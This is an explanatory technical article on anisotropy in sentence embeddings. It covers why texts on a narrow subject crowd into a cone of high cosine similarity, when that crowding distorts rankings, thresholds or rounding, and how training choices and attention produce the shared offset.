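# Anisotropy in sentence embeddings: why specialised texts crowd together and when fine distinctions are lost

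## Sentence embeddings, cosine similarity and the narrow cone

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a piece of text. Despite the name "sentence embedding", the text can be anything from one word to several pages. The numbers are the coordinates of an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and designers of encoders want the arrows for texts with similar meanings to point in similar directions. A search system compares the arrow for a query with the arrows for its stored documents. Other programs use the same comparison to group documents or find duplicates.

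In a collection about one narrow subject, the embeddings often point in similar directions, and their similarity scores can all fall within a few hundredths of each other. This uneven use of the available directions is called anisotropy. Sometimes an encoder with such close scores can no longer tell the texts apart, but it may still rank them correctly.

The reason for compressing a text into one vector is speed. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 50 million runs, or 65 hours, if BERT, a language model from Google, had to process every pair jointly. Their encoder computed 10,000 embeddings in about five seconds, and comparing them took a hundredth of a second. But the encoder compresses each text without reference to the others, so the comparison can use a detail that separates two near-identical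 documents only if the vectors preserve it.

### From tokens to one vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, and a stack of layers then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding tokens. The results are called contextual token vectors, and "bank" gets a different one in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google encoder with 24 layers and 768 numbers per token, so for a text of 50 tokens the last layer outputs 50 vectors of 768 numbers each.

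Pooling turns the 50 vectors into one. Mean pooling averages them:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

where h₁ to h_L are the token vectors and L is the number of tokens. First-token pooling keeps only the vector of the first token, which in BERT and its relatives is a special marker in front of every input. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one. That is the usual choice for models such as GPT-2 that process text strictly from left to right, because, as *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) explains, only the final token's vector draws on the complete text.

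No pooling method is best in every case. Schechter Vera and colleagues got their best benchmark average from mean pooling, 53.6 against 52.6 to 53.1 for the alternatives. *M3DR* (2025), a paper on document search across languages and images, reports a large gap in favour of last-token pooling, which scored 49.31 on retrieval against 35.85 for mean pooling. Both encoders descend from Google's Gemma 3. The difference probably has to do with attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. EmbeddingGemma lets every token draw on the whole text, whereas in a left-to-right model the early tokens can't draw on later ones, so including them in the average dilutes the result. Last-token pooling isn't clearly better even for left-to-right models, since *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token embeddings deteriorate sharply as inputs get longer while mean pooling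 remains stable.

### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

The standard comparison between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The denominator is the product of the two lengths. Take three vectors in the plane, a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (−4, 3), each of length 5. For a and b the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For a and c the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves both cosines unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both double. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so it is 0.04 between a and b and 1 between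 a and c.

### Three kinds of encoder

Much of the disagreement about anisotropy comes from comparing encoders that were trained very differently. Raw language-model vectors are the pooled outputs of a model such as BERT, GPT-2 or Qwen2.5, with no further processing. These models learned to predict words in running text, and that training does not require the angles between sentence vectors to be meaningful.

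General retrieval-trained encoders start from such a model and are trained further on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article, so that cosine similarity tracks relevance. Examples include the E5 and BGE families, EmbeddingGemma, and the small and very widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The last was trained on more than a billion pairs, according to *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022).

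Some encoders are trained on specialised text. SPECTER2, for example, was trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, applied it to 120,323 papers on transport research and still had to deal with cosines compressed into a narrow band. An encoder trained on science in general can place transport papers as close together as a general-purpose encoder places scientific papers.

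### Anisotropy and its two forms

A cloud of vectors is isotropic if its vectors are spread equally over all directions. Two vectors picked at random from such a cloud have a cosine of zero on average. A cloud can depart from isotropy in two main ways, which have different consequences.

One is a shared offset, a component added to every vector, which moves the mean vector far from zero. Adding (10, 10) to each of the vectors a, b and c above makes all three point up and to the right, forming the narrow cone. The cosine of a and c rises from 0 to 0.95, and that of a and b from 0.96 to 0.997. A subject common to every text in a corpus can act as the same kind of offset.

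The other is unequal variance. A large cloud of points spread evenly over the four positions (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) has a mean of zero, so it has no offset. Yet the cosine between any two different positions is 0.98, −0.98 or −1, because the first coordinate almost entirely determines it. The average cosine over random pairs is zero, so someone who checked only that average would miss the problem. Researchers call a direction that holds this much of the variance dominant, or a rogue dimension if it is a single coordinate.

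Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both forms in the word vectors of the time, which gave each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In well-known collections such as word2vec and GloVe, the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After subtracting the mean, they found that about 10 of the 300 directions held far more variance than the rest. The top two correlated closely with word frequency, so cosine similarity partly reflected how common the words were. Removing the mean and a few top directions improved most of their test scores.

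Contextual vectors turned out to be even more anisotropic. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences from a public similarity test through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older contextual model, and used 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences to estimate the average cosine between random words in each layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was isotropic. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic in higher layers, though BERT's next-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

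Given these figures, any cosine score should be read relative to the average for random words. If that average is 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than an average pair of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity before interpreting it.

That study concerned single tokens, but mean pooling passes the problem on to whole sentences. The component that all tokens share comes through an average intact, while the parts in which they differ partly cancel. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured sentence embeddings from nineteen encoders on seven general-language datasets and recorded the two forms separately. Seven of the encoders show the spread:

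| Encoder | Kind | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | raw | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | raw | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | raw | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BERT-base | raw | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | retrieval-trained | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | retrieval-trained | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | retrieval-trained | 0.018 | 0.4% |

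An even split over GPT-2's 768 coordinates would give each about 0.13 percent, so 41 percent is about 300 times an even share. E5-large has a large offset, but no coordinate dominates much. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average cosine than E5-large, but 15 percent of its variance is in one coordinate.

The literature uses "anisotropic" for both conditions. Parupudi reserves the term for concentrated variance and counts E5-large among the well-spread encoders, but by Ethayarajh's measure E5-large is more anisotropic than the middle layers of GPT-2. An offset can also lie in a single coordinate. Xiao and colleagues found that one of the 768 coordinates in raw vectors from the language model MPNet supplied 55 percent of the similarity between occurrences of the same word. They point out that if such a coordinate is large but barely varies, removing it would have little effect on the relative order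 of similarities.

### Four measures of order

Average cosine describes the scores, and a separate test has to establish whether they are any use. Four outcome measures recur in the experiments:

- Spearman correlation compares the order in which an encoder ranks pairs of texts with the order of human similarity ratings, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for complete reversal, and papers often multiply it by 100.
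- MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank) gives each query 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if none appears in the top ten, and averages over queries.
- NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) credits every relevant result in the top ten, with less credit further down (half as much in third place as in first), and divides by the best total possible.
- Top-k accuracy is the share of queries with a correct result among the first k.

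All four depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score s with 0.9 + 0.1s changes none of them, even though it compresses the full range of scores to between 0.8 and 1.

By this standard, raw BERT does poorly. Reimers and Gurevych averaged Spearman correlations over seven sets of human ratings and got 54.81 for BERT with mean pooling and 29.19 with first-token pooling. Averaging older GloVe word vectors scored 61.32. After further training on sentence pairs, a BERT of the same size reached 74.89.

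### Narrow scores and lost distinctions

Users often confuse a narrow score range with a lost distinction. Similarities can sit close together without losing a distinction, which happens only when they rank a difference in meaning wrongly or don't register it at all. In a discussion thread titled *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of a retrieval-trained encoder posted a score of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read" and 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound". Someone replied that small gaps are fine as long as relevant pairs score higher than irrelevant ones. The model card for *e5 large* gives the same advice and puts the usual range of scores at 0.7 to 1.0, a by-product of a training setting. The advice looks sound on general text, where the ten encoders that Parupudi classes as well spread, including E5-large, averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.857 on a standard similarity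 test. The order may not hold up on a homogeneous corpus.

Sentence vectors can hold a good deal of information about categories even when their cosines barely differ. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) embedded 2,168 invoices from clients of a British accountancy firm, which professional accountants had sorted into 12 categories. With mean-pooled raw vectors from the language model DeBERTa, the average cosine was 0.938 between invoices in the same category and 0.930 between invoices in different categories. A simple linear classifier trained on the same vectors still reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.78 for subcontractor invoices and 0.70 for fuel, though only 0.28 for freight. This doesn't prove that the cosines were in the right order, because a classifier can reweight the coordinates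 and plain cosine can't.

The retrieval-trained all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave much better cosine similarities on the same invoices, 0.478 within categories and 0.249 between them. Its classifier scored around 0.8 or better on eleven of the twelve categories, but only 0.12 on Directors' Loan Account. An invoice in that category may be identical to one for an ordinary purchase, because the category depends on whether the director or the business paid, and no encoder can separate identical texts. This can't fully explain the low score, because a lookup table that assigned each vendor to its most frequent category scored 0.44 on the same invoices. The text therefore contained some evidence that the classifier failed to extract from the embeddings.

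## The arithmetic of cosine distance when texts share a subject

Geometry alone accounts for much of the crowding in a homogeneous corpus. If all the embeddings share a component, a few lines of algebra give the distances between them and the conditions under which the crowding preserves a ranking.

### Average cosine and the mean vector

Scale all n embeddings of a corpus to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors equals their dot product. Let μ be the mean vector, ‖μ‖ its length, and S the average cosine over all pairs of different texts. The squared length of μ is the sum of all n² dot products, divided by n². Of these products, n pair a vector with itself and equal 1, while the other n(n − 1) average S. Therefore

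‖μ‖² = (1 + (n − 1)S) / n, or equivalently S = (n‖μ‖² − 1) / (n − 1).

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in a proof about long texts. For a large corpus, the average cosine S is almost exactly ‖μ‖², so 10,000 embeddings with a mean of length 0.9 have an average cosine of 0.81. The length of the mean determines both the average cosine and the spread around the mean, because for unit vectors the average squared distance to μ is 1 − ‖μ‖², as *OmniEVIE* (2026) notes in a discussion of document clusters.

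Papers sometimes present these quantities as separate evidence. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine of random pairs and the ratio of the mean vector's length to the average vector length, and calls the two measures complementary. For unit vectors, the average cosine is practically the square of that ratio, though the match can be somewhat less close when vectors have unequal lengths. *IsoScore* (2021) makes the related criticism that subtracting the mean brings the average cosine to about zero, however unevenly the points are spread.

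Gao and colleagues also give an example in which the average cosine distance does little to predict how well an encoder performs. They embedded sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with three retrieval-trained encoders. The average distance settled near 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet, which corresponds to mean vectors of length 0.89, 0.63 and 0.45. Yet the three perform broadly alike on practical tasks.

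### Two shared parts and a residual

A simple model shows how a common subject shortens distances. Write each embedding as

x = √0.60 · g + √0.25 · d + √0.15 · r

where g is a direction common to all texts in the language, d is a direction common to one domain, and r is a residual specific to the text. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The squared weights 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to 1, so x has length 1 too. The weights are invented for illustration. (Why encoders acquire a part common to all texts is a question about their training.)

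In the dot product of two such vectors, the products of perpendicular parts are zero. The general part contributes 0.60 to every cosine. The domain part contributes 0.25 if the texts share a domain and 0 if they don't, assuming different domains are perpendicular. The residuals contribute 0.15 times s, where s is the cosine between them, or the residual similarity.

| Pair of texts | Cosine | Cosine distance | Angle |
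|---|---|---|---|
| Different domains, unrelated (s = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 53° |
| Same domain, unrelated (s = 0) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 32° |
| Same domain, closely related (s = 0.8) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 14° |

In this domain, texts with nothing specific in common are 0.15 apart, which someone used to distances around 0.40 on mixed text would probably take as a sign of close similarity. The model also implies that domain always outweighs detail in a mixed collection. A text from another domain can't have a cosine similarity above 0.75, even if its residual matches perfectly, while every unrelated text from the right domain has a similarity of 0.85.

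Unrelated residuals are only approximately perpendicular, and the approximation improves with dimension. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots the cosines of random pairs from evenly spread clouds and finds a broad range in 16 dimensions that narrows as dimensions are added. The standard deviation is one over the square root of the dimension, or 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.036 for 768. Multiplying 0.036 by 0.15 gives 0.005, so about 95 percent of unrelated pairs in the domain would have cosines between 0.84 and 0.86. Real residuals probably vary in far fewer than 768 independent directions, which would make this range wider.

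What texts share depends on the corpus as well as the encoder. Narrowing a corpus to one topic within the domain makes some of the residual common to all the remaining texts, so the typical distance between texts shrinks again, although no vector has changed. This may be why Choi's transport papers crowded together under an encoder trained on scientific text.

### Equal shares leave the ranking intact

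Now combine everything that a corpus shares into one unit direction c with squared weight w, which is 0.85 in the single-domain case above. A query and a document with the same w are

q = √w · c + √(1 − w) · r_q and x = √w · c + √(1 − w) · r_x

and since both residuals are perpendicular to c,

cos(q, x) = w + (1 − w)s.

If two documents have residual similarities s₁ and s₂ to the query, their scores differ by (1 − w)(s₁ − s₂), which has the same sign as s₁ − s₂ for any w below 1. The document with the more similar residual therefore ranks higher, whether w is 0.1 or 0.99. Herman (2026) proves this as a lemma in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* and extends it to search systems that keep one vector per token.

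The angles shrink too. Herman shows that if two residuals are an angle θ apart, the full vectors are an angle φ apart, where sin(φ/2) = √(1 − w) · sin(θ/2). With w = 0.85, residuals at right angles give full vectors 32 degrees apart, which matches the table.

### Unequal shares can reverse it

The proof needs every document to have the same shared weight. If the query has squared weight a and a document has squared weight b, the score becomes

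cos(q, x) = √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) · s

as Herman notes in a remark on real embeddings. The first term now varies between documents for reasons unrelated to the query.

Suppose the query has a shared weight of 0.95. An unrelated document with the same weight scores 0.950 + 0 = 0.950. A related document with a residual similarity of 0.3 but a shared weight of only 0.85 scores 0.899 + 0.087 × 0.3, or about 0.925, so it ranks below the unrelated one. It would need a residual similarity of about 0.6 to rank higher. With a shared weight of 0.95 and the original residual similarity of 0.3, it would score 0.965 and rank first, but with a weight of 0.91 it would still rank fractionally behind.

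The same difference in weight does not reverse the ranking in a wider cone. If the query and the unrelated document have weights of 0.30 and the related document has a weight of 0.20, the unrelated document scores 0.300 and the related one 0.469. In both examples, the difference in shared weight lowers the related document's score by a little over 0.05, but its residual similarity adds 0.22 in the wide cone and only 0.026 in the narrow one. Herman correctly observes that small deviations from equal weights cause only small errors in the scores, but in a narrow cone the differences that decide the ranking are also small.

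When embeddings lie in a narrow cone, uneven shared weights can therefore distort a ranking. Generic passages and boilerplate plausibly have the largest shared part, but this has to be measured.

### What centring does to a ranking

Centring subtracts μ from the embeddings, and its effect depends on which ones. If only the documents are centred, the dot product of a query with a document becomes

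q · (x − μ) = q · x − q · μ.

The subtracted term is the same for every document, so the ranking stays exactly as it was. If the query is centred too,

(q − μ) · (x − μ) = q · x − μ · x − q · μ + μ · μ.

For a given query the last two terms are constant, but μ · x differs from document to document. The new ranking therefore follows q · x − μ · x, which is each document's original score minus its dot product with the mean. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013) derived this result for pairs of documents in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) gives a more general version, in which adding any vector v to a query reorders the documents as if v · x had been added to each score. An engineer can therefore get the centred ranking by subtracting μ from the query and leaving the stored documents unchanged.

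In the narrow-cone example, suppose μ lies along the shared direction and has length 0.95. The unrelated document's score then falls by 0.926 to 0.024, and the related document's falls by 0.876 to 0.049, which restores the right order. The cosines between the fully centred vectors are about 0.01 and 0.29, close to the residual similarities of 0 and 0.3 that the shared part had hidden.

Centring doesn't help a system that ranks by straight-line distance, because subtracting μ moves every point by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so a distance search over the original embeddings gives the same ranking as cosine, and it still gives that original ranking after centring. The dot product of centred vectors ranks documents differently from their cosine because the vectors no longer have equal lengths. Documents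 near the mean have short vectors and score lower.

### Hubs

The term μ · x is also the average of the dot products between a document x and every text in the corpus, so a document that points towards the mean is, on average, more similar to those texts. Suzuki and colleagues consider two documents, h and l, where h has the larger dot product with the mean. For a randomly drawn query, the expected difference in their scores is (h − l) · μ, so h scores higher on average. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, h scores higher than l for more than half of all queries.

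Hubs are documents that often appear among the nearest neighbours of others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counts how many other points have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if a few points appear very often, others must appear rarely or never. For 10,000 points scattered at random in a cube, the skewness of these counts at k = 5 (zero for a symmetrical distribution) rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. In 3 dimensions the counts had almost no relation to a point's distance from the mean, but in 100 dimensions points closer to the mean tended to have higher counts, with a Spearman correlation of −0.87 between distance and count.

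High dimension strengthens the effect because distances become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that a point slightly closer to the mean than the rest can then become a hub, the nearest neighbour of many others, while remaining far from all of them. Radovanović and colleagues found, however, that hubs did not form when they drew points from a normal distribution centred on the origin and compared them by cosine. The mean of such points is about zero, so μ · x gives none of them an advantage. The researchers don't expect to meet this case often in practice.

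*HypRAG* (2026) measured hubs in text search, with 6,980 queries over 100,000 passages from the web-search collection MS MARCO. With first-token pooling, 97.45 percent of the passages never appeared in any query's top ten. At least 30 percent had to be left out, because 6,980 lists of ten can hold at most 69,800 different passages. But only 2,550 passages appeared at all, an average of 27 times each.

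Hubs can also mislead a classifier that copies the labels of a text's neighbours. In a simulation by Suzuki and colleagues with ten overlapping clusters, 22.7 percent of the ten nearest neighbours came from the right cluster, and centring raised the share to 31.6 percent. On 2,000 newsgroup posts represented by word counts, centring lowered the skewness from 4.37 to 1.56 and raised accuracy from 76.5 to 79.0 percent.

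Distance from the overall mean doesn't fully explain hubs. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs usually lie near the centre of their own cluster, and that hubness correlates more closely with the number of independent directions in the data than with the number of coordinates. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Localized centering*, report that ordinary centring doesn't work against a kind of hub that forms when the sample is very large. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) mentions a competing account in which hubs come from steep changes in density, for instance at the edge of the data, rather than from high dimension alone. Distance from the overall mean may explain more in a homogeneous corpus than in a mixed one, because a homogeneous corpus is more like a single cluster with a single centre. It can still contain smaller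 clusters, each with its own hubs.

### Fixed thresholds

Many programs accept a match whenever the cosine exceeds a fixed threshold t. Since the cosine is w + (1 − w)s, where w is the shared weight and s is the residual similarity, a pair passes when s exceeds (t − w)/(1 − w). With t = 0.90, s must exceed 0.75 in a corpus with a shared weight of 0.60, but only 0.33 where the shared weight is 0.85. If the shared weight is 0.95, even unrelated texts pass. A threshold tuned on mixed text can therefore fail on a homogeneous corpus with the same encoder, even if the encoder ranks every pair correctly.

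Changing the encoder has the same effect. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) tested caches that reuse a stored chatbot answer when a new query resembles an old one. Random queries had an average cosine of about 0 under MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 under gte-base, so a threshold of 0.55, which was sensible for MiniLM, would have matched practically any two queries under gte-base. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.85, the median similarity of a query to its nearest neighbour under gte-base. They also raised a second threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, because at 0.90 between 47 and 89 percent of neighbours that only shared a topic counted as matches.

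*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared encoders with human judgements and found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. It then fitted an increasing curve from cosines to human ratings for each encoder, after which a single threshold selected pairs with nearly the same precision across encoders. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings, though the encoders remained comparable with each other. Calibration can't correct ranking errors, because an increasing curve doesn't change the order of any two pairs.

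Similarity thresholds can carry over from one encoder to another less well than rankings do, even when the rankings also differ. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms matched across languages, two encoders scored the same 18,785 pairs. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.784, but the number of pairs above a given threshold differed substantially.

### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so scores in a narrow range can round to the same value. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/2048 apart, or about 0.0005. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, they are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004, because it uses more of its bits for the range of sizes it can represent.

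With a shared weight of 0.85, residual similarities from 0 to 1 produce scores from 0.85 to 1. Half precision has about 300 values in that interval and bfloat16 about 38. With a shared weight of 0.95, bfloat16 has only 13, and one step corresponds to a difference of 0.08 in residual similarity. Documents whose residual similarities differ by less than that often receive the same score. The narrow range does destroy distinctions here, but the loss occurs after encoding, when the score is rounded.

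Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, ran encoders in bfloat16 on 717 English queries with 100 candidate passages each, and compared the best and worst NDCG@10 that different orderings of tied passages could produce. The average gap was 4.6 points for multilingual-e5-large and 1.9 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The larger gap is consistent with the high, narrow range of scores typical of the E5 family, though two encoders are weak evidence. With ordinary evaluation code, multilingual-e5-large scored 65.7 in bfloat16, against 64.8 in full 32-bit precision, probably because the code broke ties by position in the dataset, where relevant passages tended to come first.

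The remedy takes little extra computation. Yang and colleagues kept the encoder in bfloat16 and computed only the final scores in 32 bits. The gap fell to zero for both encoders, and multilingual-e5-large again scored 64.8. The embeddings still held the differences that rounding had removed from the scores, because the coordinates of a unit vector with many dimensions are small, and floating-point steps are finer near zero than near 1.

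### From the model to real encoders

The algebra takes the shared weights as given, but real embeddings don't come with their shared and residual parts labelled. We can compute the mean of a corpus and each document's component along it, but what is left over isn't necessarily meaning. The residual may reflect a text's length or format, or the frequency of its words, which Mu and Viswanath found in the leading directions of older word vectors. A single coordinate can also dominate the residuals, which makes s a poor guide to similarity. Nor does the algebra show that two texts with different meanings have different residuals.

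Experiments can test whether documents share the mean equally. If μ · x were the same for every document, centring would change no ranking. Herman tried centring on four encoders that keep a vector for each token, using questions and passages from Wikipedia, and between 60 and 84 percent of the original top 100 stayed in the top 100, so the condition clearly fails for those encoders. But a changed ranking isn't necessarily a better one. For a broad query about the domain, the best answer may be a survey article that touches on everything in the corpus. Such an article could well lie close to the mean, and centring would then push it down the list.

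## How language models come to produce a narrow cone

Raw language-model vectors contain the shared component described in the last section even before anyone trains the model to compare sentences. Researchers have proposed four sources for it: the treatment of rare words in next-word training, the attention mechanism, a few oversized coordinates, and the pooling of many token vectors into one. The founding papers, published from 2019 to 2022, studied older models such as BERT and GPT-2. Newer work has corrected some of these papers and shows that recent models differ a great deal.

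### Rare words and the vocabulary table

A language model stores one vector for each entry in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it computes a hidden state h, the last layer's vector for the current position, and takes the dot product of h with every vocabulary vector. The softmax function turns these dot products into probabilities. Training then adjusts each vocabulary vector according to p, the probability the model gave that word. The vector of the word that came next moves towards h, in proportion to (1 − p) · h, and all the others move away from h, in proportion to −p · h.

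In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues argued that this produces a cone. More than 90 percent of the words in their translation data had frequencies below 0.1 percent. A rare word is almost never the right answer, so nearly every training step pushes its vector away from a hidden state. If one direction points away from all the hidden states, the vectors of rare words drift that way together. Gao and colleagues proved that the best vector for a word that never occurs is infinitely long and points in such a direction. They also argued that two rare words should end up close together because they are absent from almost the same sentences. In their translation model, nearly all cosines between word vectors were positive. Penalising those cosines during training improved translation by about one point of BLEU, a standard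 measure of translation quality.

The argument needs a direction that points away from every hidden state, and one exists only if all hidden states lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. The paper's explanation is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector so that its coordinates n₁ to n_d average zero, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number g and adds a learned number b. Since h_j = g_j n_j + b_j and the n_j sum to zero, the sum of h_j / g_j equals the sum of b_j / g_j, which is the same for every text. Unless that sum is zero, all hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Many recent models, including Meta's Llama family, use a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the average nor adds b, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

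According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the cone in the vocabulary table is just a shared offset. After the mean vector is subtracted, the word vectors spread almost evenly. Biś and colleagues still attributed the offset to the constant pushing of rare words, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this explanation is incomplete. Under plain gradient descent, the pushes on all the word vectors always cancel, so the mean vector never moves. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three words with predicted probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The three vectors move by 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which add up to zero.

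Language models usually learn with an optimiser called Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. Rare words have small past gradients, so Adam magnifies their steps. If the third word is 100 times rarer than the other two, its step grows about tenfold relative to theirs. The moves become 0.5h, −0.3h and −2h, and the mean shifts away from h.

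To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in whether Adam used a separate measure for each word or, in their variant Coupled Adam, one average for all words. The table shows results for their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The offset is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the word vectors. The last two columns give the correlation between the cosines and human ratings of word similarity.

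| Training tokens | Offset, Adam | Offset, Coupled Adam | Word similarity, Adam | Word similarity, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

With ordinary Adam, the offset grows during training. An offset of 0.82 corresponds to an average cosine of roughly 0.67. Because only the optimiser changed, the comparison with Coupled Adam is unusually direct evidence that the optimiser contributes to the offset. The poor word-similarity scores are harder to attribute to the offset alone, because Coupled Adam also reversed the relation between a word's frequency and the length of its vector.

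Training does little to remove the offset because predictions don't depend on it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean from every output vector leaves the probabilities unchanged, since it lowers every word's score by the same amount. (Centring only the documents leaves a search ranking unchanged for the same reason.) At high learning rates, however, the offset lets the scores grow until training becomes unstable, and centring the output vectors after each step prevented this.

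The main problem with this account is that it explains the vocabulary table, while sentence embeddings come from hidden states. Weight tying, which uses a single table for both input and output, is one link between the two. In a tied model, every token enters the network already carrying the offset. But Stollenwerk and colleagues trace the shift to the output side, and Shravan (2026) points out in *Kronecker Embeddings* that several large recent models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, keep separate tables. In those models, the output table's offset need not appear in the input table. Shravan also compared the input tables of six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's was about 60 times more anisotropic than the next highest, so modern language models have no typical input geometry.

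Word frequency still affects recent models, but some much more than others. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked each token's vector through the later stages of training and measured how far it moved from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, which read left to right, frequent tokens stayed much closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, which reads in both directions, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker in EuroBERT because it has a different training task and its training data was deliberately balanced across languages.

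### Self-attention

Rare words do not seem to be the only cause of the cone, because it also appears in models that read single characters or bytes. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* tested several of these models, and all had high average cosines in at least one layer. Those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to have even higher ones. In the speech models it tested, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most image models built on attention were anisotropic, but MiT was isotropic and ViT had low cosines throughout. Most convolutional networks, which process images without attention, were isotropic.

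The researchers tested whether the architecture itself favours a cone by adding the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained block with BERT's starting weights. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, however long the added vector was. Attention also became sharper, with each token putting more of its weight on a few others.

Some algebra helps to explain the sharpening. In attention, each token i computes a query q_i and each token j a key k_j, and the weight that i gives to j grows with q_i · k_j. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation a_i, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation b_j. Then

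q_i · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + a_i · k̄ + q̄ · b_j + a_i · b_j.

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when softmax turns the scores into weights. The third, q̄ · b_j, adds the same bonus to token j's score for every query, much like the bonus that makes some documents hubs. This bonus grows with the length of q̄, so a common offset in the queries gives the network an easy way to make all tokens attend to the same few tokens. In checkpoints saved during BERT's training, the average queries and keys drifted along a shared line as attention sharpened. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* suggests that training rewards sharp attention and that the drift is a result.

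This evidence leaves the direction of cause and effect open, and later work suggests the reverse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of the text's content. The sinks consistently appeared in the layers after the one where the first token's vector had become very large and almost fixed in direction. On that account, the nearly fixed vector causes the uneven attention.

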